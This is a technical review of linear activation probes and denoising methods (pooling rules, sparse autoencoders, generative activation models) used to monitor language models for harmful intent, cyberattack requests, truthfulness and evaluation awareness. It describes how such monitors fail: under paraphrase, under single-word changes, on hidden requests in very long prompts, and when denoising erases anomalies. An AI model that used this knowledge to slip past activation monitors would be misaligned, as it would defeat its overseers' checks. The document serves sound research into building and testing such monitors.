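A linear probe scores an activation vector $h$ as $z = w \cdot h + b$. Suppose that noise $\varepsilon$ changes every entry of $h$ independently, with standard deviation $\tau$. The score changes by $w \cdot \varepsilon$, and the variances of the terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\tau^2, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(z) = \tau\,\|w\|$$

With weights of 3 and 4, the weight vector has length 5, so noise of $\tau = 0.1$ moves the score by about 0.5. If the score is 1 above the decision threshold without noise, normally distributed noise pushes it below the threshold in 2.3% of cases. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both the noise in the score and its distance from a threshold at zero, so smaller weights don't necessarily make a probe more robust.

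The size of $\tau$ is meaningful only relative to the natural spread of the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that, among texts with the same label, the average variance per entry is about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would therefore be ten times the natural spread in the LLaMA model and less than 2% of it in the Gemma model.

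Independent noise is a reasonable model of rounding errors, but not of rewording. A paraphrase shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$ and the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which can be as large as $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$. As with random changes to an image, independent noise of the same length shifts the score by much less than this maximum, typically 64 times less for activation vectors with 4,096 entries. A probe can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail when someone replaces a word.

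### Noise during fitting acts as a penalty

Some noise may already be present in the activations used to fit the probe, or the developer may add it on purpose. For a least-squares probe with label $y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\big(y - w \cdot (h + \varepsilon)\big)^2\Big] = (y - w \cdot h)^2 + \tau^2\|w\|^2.$$

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero. On average, fitting on noisy activations is therefore the same as fitting on clean ones with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). If the activations vary with standard deviation $s$ along some direction, independently of other directions, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight for that direction by $s^2/(s^2 + \tau^2)$. With $\tau = 1$, a direction with $s = 10$ keeps 99% of its weight and a direction with $s = 0.1$ keeps 1%.

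This can suppress a weak direction that predicts the label. Suppose the label is −1 or 1, and one activation is always exactly 0.1 times the label. Another activation is −10 or 10 and has the same sign as the label in 80% of examples. On clean data, least squares gives the weak activation a weight of 10, ignores the strong one and makes no errors. With noise of $\tau = 1$, the weights become 0.064 and 0.059. The weak activation then contributes 0.006 to the score and the strong one 0.59, so the strong one determines the prediction and the probe misclassifies 20% of clean examples.

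The penalized probe is the better choice if the noise is also present when the probe is in use. The original probe would then be right only 54% of the time, because its weight of 10 turns noise of 1 into noise of 10. But if the noise was present only during fitting, the penalty has discarded the most reliable signal.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* studies a family of probes with the same kind of penalty:

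$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. Adding independent noise of variance $\lambda$ would turn $\Sigma_W$ into $\Sigma_W + \lambda I$ and leave the averages unchanged, so each $\lambda$ corresponds to a noise level. For sentiment, the best probes on two of the three models had a $\lambda$ of three times the average natural variance, although nobody had added noise to the activations. The $\lambda$ penalty probably helps because 1,000 training reviews are too few to estimate the covariances among several thousand activation entries. Without it, the probe would rely on directions that happen to vary little in the training set.

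### Combining the scores of many tokens

The table lists five ways to turn the scores $z_1, \dots, z_T$ into one reading. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for all but the exponential moving average. The numbers are for a text of 100 tokens, a rolling window of $M = 16$ tokens, and a moving average with a weight of 0.1 on the new token. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise left in each value, before any maximum is taken, if the token scores have independent noise of standard deviation 1. The last column gives the number of tokens it takes for half of a lasting change in the scores to show up in the value.

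| Rule | Formula | Noise | Effect of a one-token spike of 10 | Tokens to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z_T$ | 1 | 10 at the last token, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | 0.10 | 0.1 | As many as came before |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$ | 0.25 | 0.63 | 8 |
| Exponential moving average | $e_t = 0.1\,z_t + 0.9\,e_{t-1}$ | 0.23 | 1 | 7 |

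The reading from a moving average can be its final or highest value. Other rules use a weighted mean of the token scores. A softmax probe gives the score $z_t$ of token $t$ a weight proportional to $\exp(z_t/\varphi)$, so a lower temperature $\varphi$ gives the highest scores more weight. An attention probe computes the weights from a separate learned vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains attention probes with three seeds and averages their scores, which reduces the variation from fitting.

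A linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the activations before applying it or averages its scores afterward, but the order matters when taking the maximum. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) combines the activations before applying the probe, so its maximum takes the largest value of each activation entry over all tokens. For example, if two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probe's weights are 1 and −1, the highest token score is 1. The entry-by-entry maximum is (1, 1), which matches neither token's activations and scores 0.

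The maximum probe reading over a text's tokens also rises with the length of the text. The largest of 100 independent Gaussian noise values with standard deviation 1 is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. A threshold that works for short texts will therefore cause more false alarms on long ones.

### The moving average with a weight of 0.1

A moving average gives the newest token a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on. Independent noise shrinks by the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

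$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \big(0.1 \times 0.9^k\big)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.81}} \approx 0.23$$

A spike of 10 on a single token raises the average by 1, and that increase then shrinks by 10% with each further token. If the scores rise from 0 to 1 and stay there, the average reaches $1 - 0.9^n$ after $n$ tokens, which is 0.47 after six tokens, 0.52 after seven and 0.90 after 22.

In a language model, noise in neighbouring scores is probably correlated, because each activation depends on the preceding tokens and neighbouring tokens share a topic. If the correlation is $\rho$ between neighbours and $\rho^k$ between tokens $k$ apart, the remaining noise is

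$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9} \cdot \frac{1 + 0.9\rho}{1 - 0.9\rho}}.$$

The remaining noise is 37% of the original for $\rho = 0.5$ and 71% for $\rho = 0.9$. Averaging does not reduce an error that affects every token equally. The mean loses even more of its advantage. Over 100 tokens with $\rho = 0.9$, it leaves 41% of the noise instead of 10%. The response to a single spike and the delay of seven tokens stay the same because they depend only on the weights. But if a misleading word raises its own score and the next nine by 10, the average peaks at 6.5, compared with 1 if the word raises only its own score.

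He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, say that token scores are often noisy, and smooth them twice, first with a 16-token mean and then with this moving average. If the noise is independent across tokens, the two steps together leave 18% of it, compared with 23% for the moving average alone. The extra smoothing protects mainly against spikes. A one-token spike of 10 peaks at 0.5 after both steps, but a lasting change takes 16 tokens to reach half its full effect, more than twice as long as with the moving average alone.

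### Where the signal lies

Averaging reduces noise, but it also dilutes a signal that only some tokens carry. Suppose that $m$ of $T$ tokens, including the last, carry a signal of equal strength, and that the noise is independent. The mean keeps $m/T$ of the signal and $1/\sqrt T$ of the noise, so compared with reading the last token, it multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

$$\frac{m/T}{1/\sqrt T} = \frac{m}{\sqrt T}.$$

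In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is better if more than ten tokens carry the signal.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares the rules for truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness texts were true or false answers to questions, and the sentiment texts were restaurant and shop reviews. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

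| Concept | Model | Last token | Change with mean | Change with maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

The mean was significantly worse for truthfulness in LLaMA and Gemma but not in Qwen. Its small gains for sentiment were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. These results fit the idea that the position of the signal matters. A language model processes text from left to right, so nothing in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false until the last word. In a review, complaints about the food, the service and the bill all express the same sentiment, so many tokens carry the signal.

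The large losses with the maximum need a different explanation. For the mean, the experiment fitted a probe on averaged activations, but for the maximum it applied the last-token probe to every token. Activations in the middle of a text can have a different average and spread from those at the last token, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe fitted on all tokens would do.

McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite ranking for another concept. Their probes read activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. The last token did consistently badly, which the researchers attribute to the stakes often depending on the whole conversation. The two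 maximum rules nearly matched the best probes on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because single words are enough to show high stakes there.

A single word can still strongly affect a weighted mean, because an attention probe can give that word most of the weight, leaving the other tokens little influence. In one study, an attention probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its classification when the word "emergency" was removed.

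He and colleagues try to prevent this by training on the average of the eight highest 16-token windows, so that several windows have to support a positive reading. But because the windows overlap, a lone spike raises this average as much as it raises a single window. One token with a score of 10 adds 0.63 to each of the 16 windows that contain it, and so to the average of the top eight. The training discourages spikes through a separate penalty on differences between window scores in harmless texts, which gives more weight to suspicious windows.

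The full method caught 36% more harmful biology conversations than a strong earlier probe when both flagged 1% of harmless ones. On the high-stakes datasets, it beat the same probe by at most 1.1 percentage points on a measure that emphasises low false-alarm rates, and trailed the best probe by up to 1.4 points. He and colleagues point out that the high-stakes conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 in the specialised datasets, and that their labels follow a looser definition.

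The choice between last-token and averaged readings can also determine whether a concept seems to be present. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. In Nemotron3-49B, last-token readings were close to chance after the earliest layers, but the average over tokens separated the two groups in the middle layers. However, benchmark questions and user requests also differ in topic and style, and an average over the whole prompt may pick up those differences.

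### One request in a million tokens

Averaging scores over tokens works worst on very long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in long prompts filled with code. The harmless long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a text of that length, a 100-token request whose tokens each score 10 points above the rest raises the mean by about 0.001.

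| Rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The moving-average probe is a mean probe with a different rule at test time, so the first two rows show the rule's effect fairly directly. Each probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. On long prompts, the moving average found nearly all the attacks but caused many more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave the new token a weight of 0.5, which leaves 58% of independent noise and lets a spike of 10 still reach 5. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, where the moving average has fewer chances to reach a high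 maximum.

A harmless discussion of an attack may contain a passage that looks malicious on its own, and taking the maximum discards the context that would explain it. Length is therefore probably not the main reason for the false alarms in conversations about security.

The probes in the last two rows pass the activations through a small neural network, so their advantage over the linear probes does not come from the rule alone. Comparing them with each other is more informative. The probe with attention over the whole text missed most of the long attacks, while the one with attention within short windows missed few and kept false alarms low. The best rule here averages over about the length of a suspicious phrase and then takes the maximum of those averages.

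Kramár and colleagues trained every kind of probe with 100 random seeds. Choosing the best seed on validation data lowered the test error by 0.003 in the median case, while switching from the linear mean probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

### Paraphrases and changed data

Averaging over tokens cannot correct a probe that has learned something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests a direction that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original questions (AUROC of at least 0.9997). On paraphrased versions of 106 held-out questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 across five models. With so few questions, AUROCs in this range are hard to distinguish from chance.

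Replacing words lowered the score about as much as rewriting the sentence or translating it into another language and back. If the paraphrases acted like noise, the larger changes should have lowered it more. The direction may depend on the exact wording, or it may fail on new questions however they are worded. Scores for the same 106 questions in their original form would distinguish between these explanations.

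*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports a more gradual decline. It tested truthfulness probes on true and false statements rephrased to look less and less like typical text, as measured by the probability the model assigned to them. The probes became less accurate as the statements became less typical, across datasets and model families. This weakness is not specific to probes, since the link between unusual wording and lower accuracy was even stronger when the model itself answered whether a statement was true (a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for a linear probe).

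The results for high-stakes probes are more encouraging. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on conversations of one language, length, tone or style and tested them on another, and accuracy did not drop significantly. For example, they trained on English and tested on Hindi. But GPT-4o wrote all of these conversations from similar instructions, so they may have shared other cues.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table shows how the choice of tokens affected a small neural-network probe that read the middle layer.

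| Tokens used | Training and test data from the same dataset | Training data from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Average over question and answer | 0.33 | 0.06 |

A test on the same dataset would have shown almost no difference between the first two rules. Averaging over the answer helped when the task changed, perhaps because the last token reflects the answer's format, which differs between tasks. Including the question hurt in both settings, as expected if most question tokens contain no information about whether the answer is right.

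The choice of layer affected the probe's score more than the choice between the last token and the average. Across two kinds of changed data, the probe scored 0.27 on the middle layer and 0.06 on the last layer. It scored 0.27 with the average over the answer's tokens and 0.20 with the answer's last token. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) accordingly picks the better of the last token and the mean for each layer. It also tests whether a probe trained on four types of error can detect a fifth.

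Even the better probes lost most of their advantage on new data. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on familiar data but 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from another task. The probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 and needed no training. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same new dataset, so the information was still in the activations, but its relation to correctness had changed. New labels help more with this problem than smoothing does. In the high-stakes experiments, adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes.

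## Denoising activations with sparse autoencoders and other learned models

Averaging over tokens combines many noisy readings of the same text, whereas a learned denoiser works on a single activation vector. It learns from millions of other activations what such vectors usually look like, then uses those patterns to reconstruct each new vector, discarding whatever they don't capture. The most studied kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs a vector from a small number of active features. Researchers train SAEs mainly to find interpretable features, not to remove noise, so what an SAE discards isn't necessarily noise.

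### How a sparse autoencoder filters an activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write an SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector and $\hat x$ is its reconstruction. The vector $a$ is much longer than $x$, often with 16,000 to a million entries, called latents. The function $\sigma$ sets almost all of them to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps the $k$ largest, and in a JumpReLU SAE it keeps every latent above a learned threshold. Each latent has its own direction in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions of the nonzero latents, perhaps 50 of them. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$, plus a penalty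 for each nonzero latent in a JumpReLU SAE.

Using an SAE as a filter assumes that the signal consists of a few strong contributions along learned directions, while noise is spread thinly over all directions. Suppose every entry of $x$ has independent noise of standard deviation $\tau$, and the encoder's weight vectors have length 1. The noise then shifts the input to each latent by about $\tau$. If 131,072 latents should be off and their thresholds are $3\tau$, noise switches on about 177 latents per token. Thresholds of $4\tau$ reduce this to about four per token, and thresholds of $5\tau$ to about one every 27 tokens. But the thresholds also remove real features that are too weak to reach them.

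Filtering activations through a sparse autoencoder helps a linear probe less than the amount of noise removed would suggest. If the 50 active directions are at right angles to one another in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the reconstruction keeps only 1.2% of the noise's squared length. However, a probe that reads along one of those directions is already unaffected by noise in all other directions, and filtering leaves the noise along its own. For such a probe, filtering helps only when the concept is absent, because the autoencoder then sets the latent to exactly zero. The benefit is larger for a badly fitted probe whose weights point partly along directions without any signal.

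Thresholds can also magnify small changes. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1, raising its input from 0.99 to 1.01 changes its output from 0 to 1.01.

### What a probe loses

Let $e = x - \hat x$ be the reconstruction error. A linear probe with weights $w$ that reads the reconstruction gives

$$w \cdot \hat x + b = (w \cdot x + b) - w \cdot e.$$

Applying a linear probe $w$ to the reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of the original activation $x$ subtracts $w \cdot e$ from the probe's reading, where $e = x - \hat x$ is the reconstruction error. This may remove noise if $w \cdot e$ is unrelated to the concept, but it removes signal if $w \cdot e$ contains the concept. A user can compute $w \cdot e$ for labelled examples and check whether the error alone separates the two classes.

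A high overall reconstruction score does not rule this out. Suppose that the activations have a total variance of 100, and that a concept moves them by $+\sqrt2$ when present and $-\sqrt2$ when absent, along a direction in which nothing else varies. The concept accounts for 2% of the variance, and a probe on the original activations detects it perfectly. A reconstruction that keeps 90% of the variance leaves an error with a variance of 10, which could include the entire concept. If it does, the probe's reading from the reconstruction is the same for every text, and its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. Only a reconstruction that keeps more than 98% of the variance is certain to preserve some of the concept.

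The training loss can even be lower when this happens. If the penalty is 3 per active latent and switching on the concept's latent reduces the squared error by 2, doing so raises the loss by 1. The loss does not account for whether the concept affects the model's output.

Fitting a new probe to the reconstructions corrects only some errors. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, were about 10% shorter than the original vectors. A new probe can make up for uniform shrinkage with larger weights. But if the concept is missing from the reconstruction, a probe can detect it only through other features that correlate with it.

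### What the error contains

To study the SAE error, Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations from each Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 model they tested. They fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $e$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large parts of activation space.

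The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the number of latents grew, which suggests that it included features that smaller SAEs had not yet learned. This is better evidence of signal than linear predictability alone. If some directions contained only noise, a perfect filter would remove exactly that noise, and a linear map could predict the removed part perfectly because it is still in $x$.

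The rest of the error stayed about the same in the middle layers regardless of how many latents the SAE had, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. The published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes that some of the error is "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates. Engels and colleagues compared the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error by training a new SAE on each. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These small differences are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

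Reconstruction errors also concentrate on particular tokens. These were mostly the same tokens for larger and smaller SAEs, so a bigger dictionary may not help with a text that a small one reconstructs badly.

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction shows whether the model uses what the SAE discards. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this at one middle layer of Llama 8B on 2,048 web texts of up to 128 tokens. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.198. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is a 22% increase in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Engels and colleagues found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. Much of what the SAE discards therefore affects the model's predictions,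 including the part that a linear map cannot predict.

Engels and colleagues also describe a 2024 finding by Gurnee that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. In later experiments, the gap disappeared when researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Random changes probably raise the loss less because most of their length falls in directions that hardly affect the output. SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as ordinary differences between activations.

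*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possible reasons for the damage. SAE training may be inadequate, the SAE may need more active latents per token, or some of the signal may be dense, meaning it does not break down into a few active features. Using an SAE as a filter assumes that the signal is sparse, which would be false for the dense part of the activation.

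### Probes with scarce, mislabelled or shifted data

Even a lossy filter could make a readout more robust, because a probe limited to a few interpretable latents might overfit less than one with thousands of raw activation entries. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

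For most of the tests, they imagined a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the chosen probe did better on test data. Where wrong labels or a shift in the data would have made the validation data misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

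| Condition | Design | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Random label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets, with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |
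| Existing label errors | Grammar dataset with disputed labels | Better than logistic regression on disputed examples |

Adding more probes to choose from can hurt by itself, since it raises the chance of picking one that did well on the validation data by luck. But this does not explain the negative results, because the best SAE probe also did worse than the best ordinary probe in direct comparisons.

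The number of latents in the SAE made little difference, but SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes. This is expected if the discarded part of the activations contains useful signal, since SAEs with more active latents discard less.

An interpretable latent can fail when the data shifts. In one dataset, a latent that detects the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task raised the AUROC on two shifted datasets by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

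Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also report that SAEs did not help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data.

The favourable result in the table comes from CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models also labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. On these sentences, a single latent matched the majority label most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression on the raw activations.

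A loose fit to the original labels explains this more simply than resistance to bad labels does. Any classifier that fits those labels loosely will get some of the disputed sentences right, and even random guessing would get half of them right. Over all sentences, the three classifiers and the original labels agreed with the vote about equally often. A classifier that copied the original labels would get 75% overall and be wrong on every disputed sentence. One that gets 40% of the disputed sentences right and still scores 75% overall must get 13% of the undisputed ones wrong.

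Most of the apparent advantage of SAE probes that read all tokens came from reading more tokens, not from the SAE. On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's highest value over the text beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the ordinary methods access to the whole text, through attention probes, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

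### Which latents are active can change easily

Users can also read latents without a probe by looking at which ones are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how stable the set of active latents is when the wording changes slightly. For each text, they had a language model write 50 versions with one word replaced by a synonym. They then measured the fraction of the $k$ strongest latents that the original shared with each new version.

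| Language model | Number of latents | Overlap after one synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

About three in ten latents changed, although the meaning of the text barely did. The strongest latents never switched off and the weakest never switched on, so the changes probably affected mainly latents near the cutoff. Suppose 50 latents have orthogonal directions and strengths of 50, 49 and so on down to 1. The weakest 15 contribute only 2.9% of the reconstruction's squared length, so replacing all of them would lower the overlap to 70% but barely change the reconstruction. A user who relies on the few strongest latents therefore has less reason to worry than the overlap suggests.

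Text changes chosen to alter the latents had a much larger effect. Even on those texts, linear probes on the raw activations failed to detect the general topic or tone only 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often. This suggests that the raw activations were more stable than the latents, but the comparison is uneven because the probes detected only a general topic or tone, while the overlap depends on dozens of latents. Testing a probe fitted to the latents on the same texts would have been a fairer comparison.

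The latents also depend on the SAE's training seed. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAEs trained with different seeds by matching each direction in one SAE with the most similar direction in the other and averaging the cosine similarities. On a small transformer trained for modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but the average similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, reaching 0.73, or 2.44 times the level for random directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear converged while the similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of a random baseline.

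A probe on the reconstruction can be stable even when SAEs trained with different seeds learn dissimilar latents. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions and still produce the same $\hat x$, and so the same probe reading. But someone who reports that latent 4,012 was active may find no counterpart to it in an SAE trained with another seed.

### Amplifying chosen latents

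Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use SAEs to clean up concept vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their method first ranks latents by the difference between their average activations in texts with and without the concept, divided by the variance within the two groups. It multiplies the top-ranked latents by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, decodes the result, and adds the original reconstruction error back. If $S$ is the set of selected latents and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, the new activation is

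$$x' = \hat x + (m-1)\sum_{j \in S} a_j d_j + e = x + (m-1)\sum_{j \in S} a_j d_j.$$

The method therefore gives the selected latents more weight when it computes the concept vector from the new activations, without removing anything. It uses the labels to separate signal from noise, treating latents that differ reliably between the two groups as signal. The ranking also favours weak latents, because halving all of a latent's activations halves the difference but quarters the variance, which doubles its score.

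The table gives the steering success rate for Llama-3.1-8B without and with the method. The success rate is the increase in the share of outputs that show the desired behaviour, compared with no steering. The difference-in-means vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

| Concept | Probe direction | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% → 22% | 18% → 24% |
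| Corrigibility | 6% → 20% | 28% → 30% |
| Short-sighted reward seeking | 14% → 18% | 12% → 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% → 22% | 38% → 44% |
| Political speech | 12% → 22% | 20% → 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% → 8% | −2% → 2% |

All twelve results improved. Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 percentage points, but corrigibility with difference in means gained only 2, which is one prompt out of the 50 used per concept. Unlike the original vectors, the method also has 35 combinations of $m$ and the number of latents to try. If they chose the best combination on the same 50 prompts, some of the gain is luck.

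Amplifying latents outside the selected set instead usually lowered success, but sometimes left it about the same. The selected latents therefore seem to contain much of the concept, but not all of it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the direction that steers a model best is often not the one that best detects the concept, so these results don't show that a readout would improve.

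### Generative models of activations

A generative model learns the whole distribution of activations without assuming that they break down into a few directions. Luo and colleagues trained such models, which they call Generative Latent Priors (GLPs), on one billion activations from web text. To denoise an activation, they rescale it so that each entry has mean 0 and variance 1, then mix it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

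$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t = 0.5$, the noise is as strong as the activation. The GLP then removes the noise in 20 small steps and returns a vector that resembles a natural activation. The method treats whatever is unusual compared with the training activations as noise.

An idealised case shows what survives. If the activations have a Gaussian distribution and the GLP is perfect, the original and denoised readings along an independent direction with natural standard deviation $s$ have a correlation of

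$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}}.$$

With 4,096 entries, a direction that accounts for 2% of the total variance has $s \approx 9$ and a correlation of 0.994, so the concept that an SAE could lose entirely in the earlier example would survive almost intact. A direction with 0.001% of the variance has $s \approx 0.2$ and a correlation of 0.2. Its denoised readings still have a natural spread, but most of that spread comes from the added noise. A user could not tell from a single reading that it was mostly noise.

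In Llama 8B, replacing activations with GLP reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. In the instruction-tuned version, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. The GLP preserves more of the information the model uses for prediction, but it has 3.4 billion parameters to the SAE's 1 billion, and the two methods discard different amounts of information. Adding noise at $t = 0.5$ mainly destroys information along weak directions and leaves strong ones almost intact, while an SAE keeps only the directions of its few active latents.

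Luo and colleagues also looked for single units that detect a concept, using the same 113 datasets as Kantamneni and colleagues. They compared SAE latents, entries of the activation vector, neurons of the language model and neurons inside the GLP. For each type of unit, they averaged the best unit's AUROC across the datasets.

| Unit | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.70 | 0.76 |
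| Entry of the activation vector | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Neuron of the language model | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Neuron inside the GLP | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The GLP did best, but the probes used its internal neurons rather than its denoised output, so this result does not test denoising. The experiments also do not measure whether readings vary less after paraphrasing or retraining.

The GLP was most successful as a denoiser in steering. Adding a strong concept vector can push an activation so far from its natural range that the language model's text becomes garbled, and the GLP made the text more fluent at the same concept strength. The same correction could harm a monitor that looks for unusual internal states, because the GLP changes those states. Luo and colleagues suggest using the GLP's loss to flag such activations, which would keep the anomaly visible.

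### Outlier tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformer activations have a different kind of artefact. A map of the vectors for the image patches should show what is in each part of the picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a few patches, mostly in uninformative background areas, have vectors of unusually large norm. These patches appear as bright spots on the map.

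The network uses the patches at these spots for its own computations, so the spots are not random noise. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the evidence. These outlier patches tend to closely resemble their neighbours, so overwriting them loses little information. Their vectors contain less information about the patch itself than the vectors of ordinary patches do, but more about the whole image.

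Blurring the map with a low-pass filter would spread the artefact. If one patch has a norm of 500 and its eight neighbours have norms of 50, the average over the 3 × 3 block is 100, twice the normal level. Darcet and colleagues add a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. During training, the network learns to use these tokens for its global computations instead of the patches. They report that the outliers disappear and the maps become smoother.

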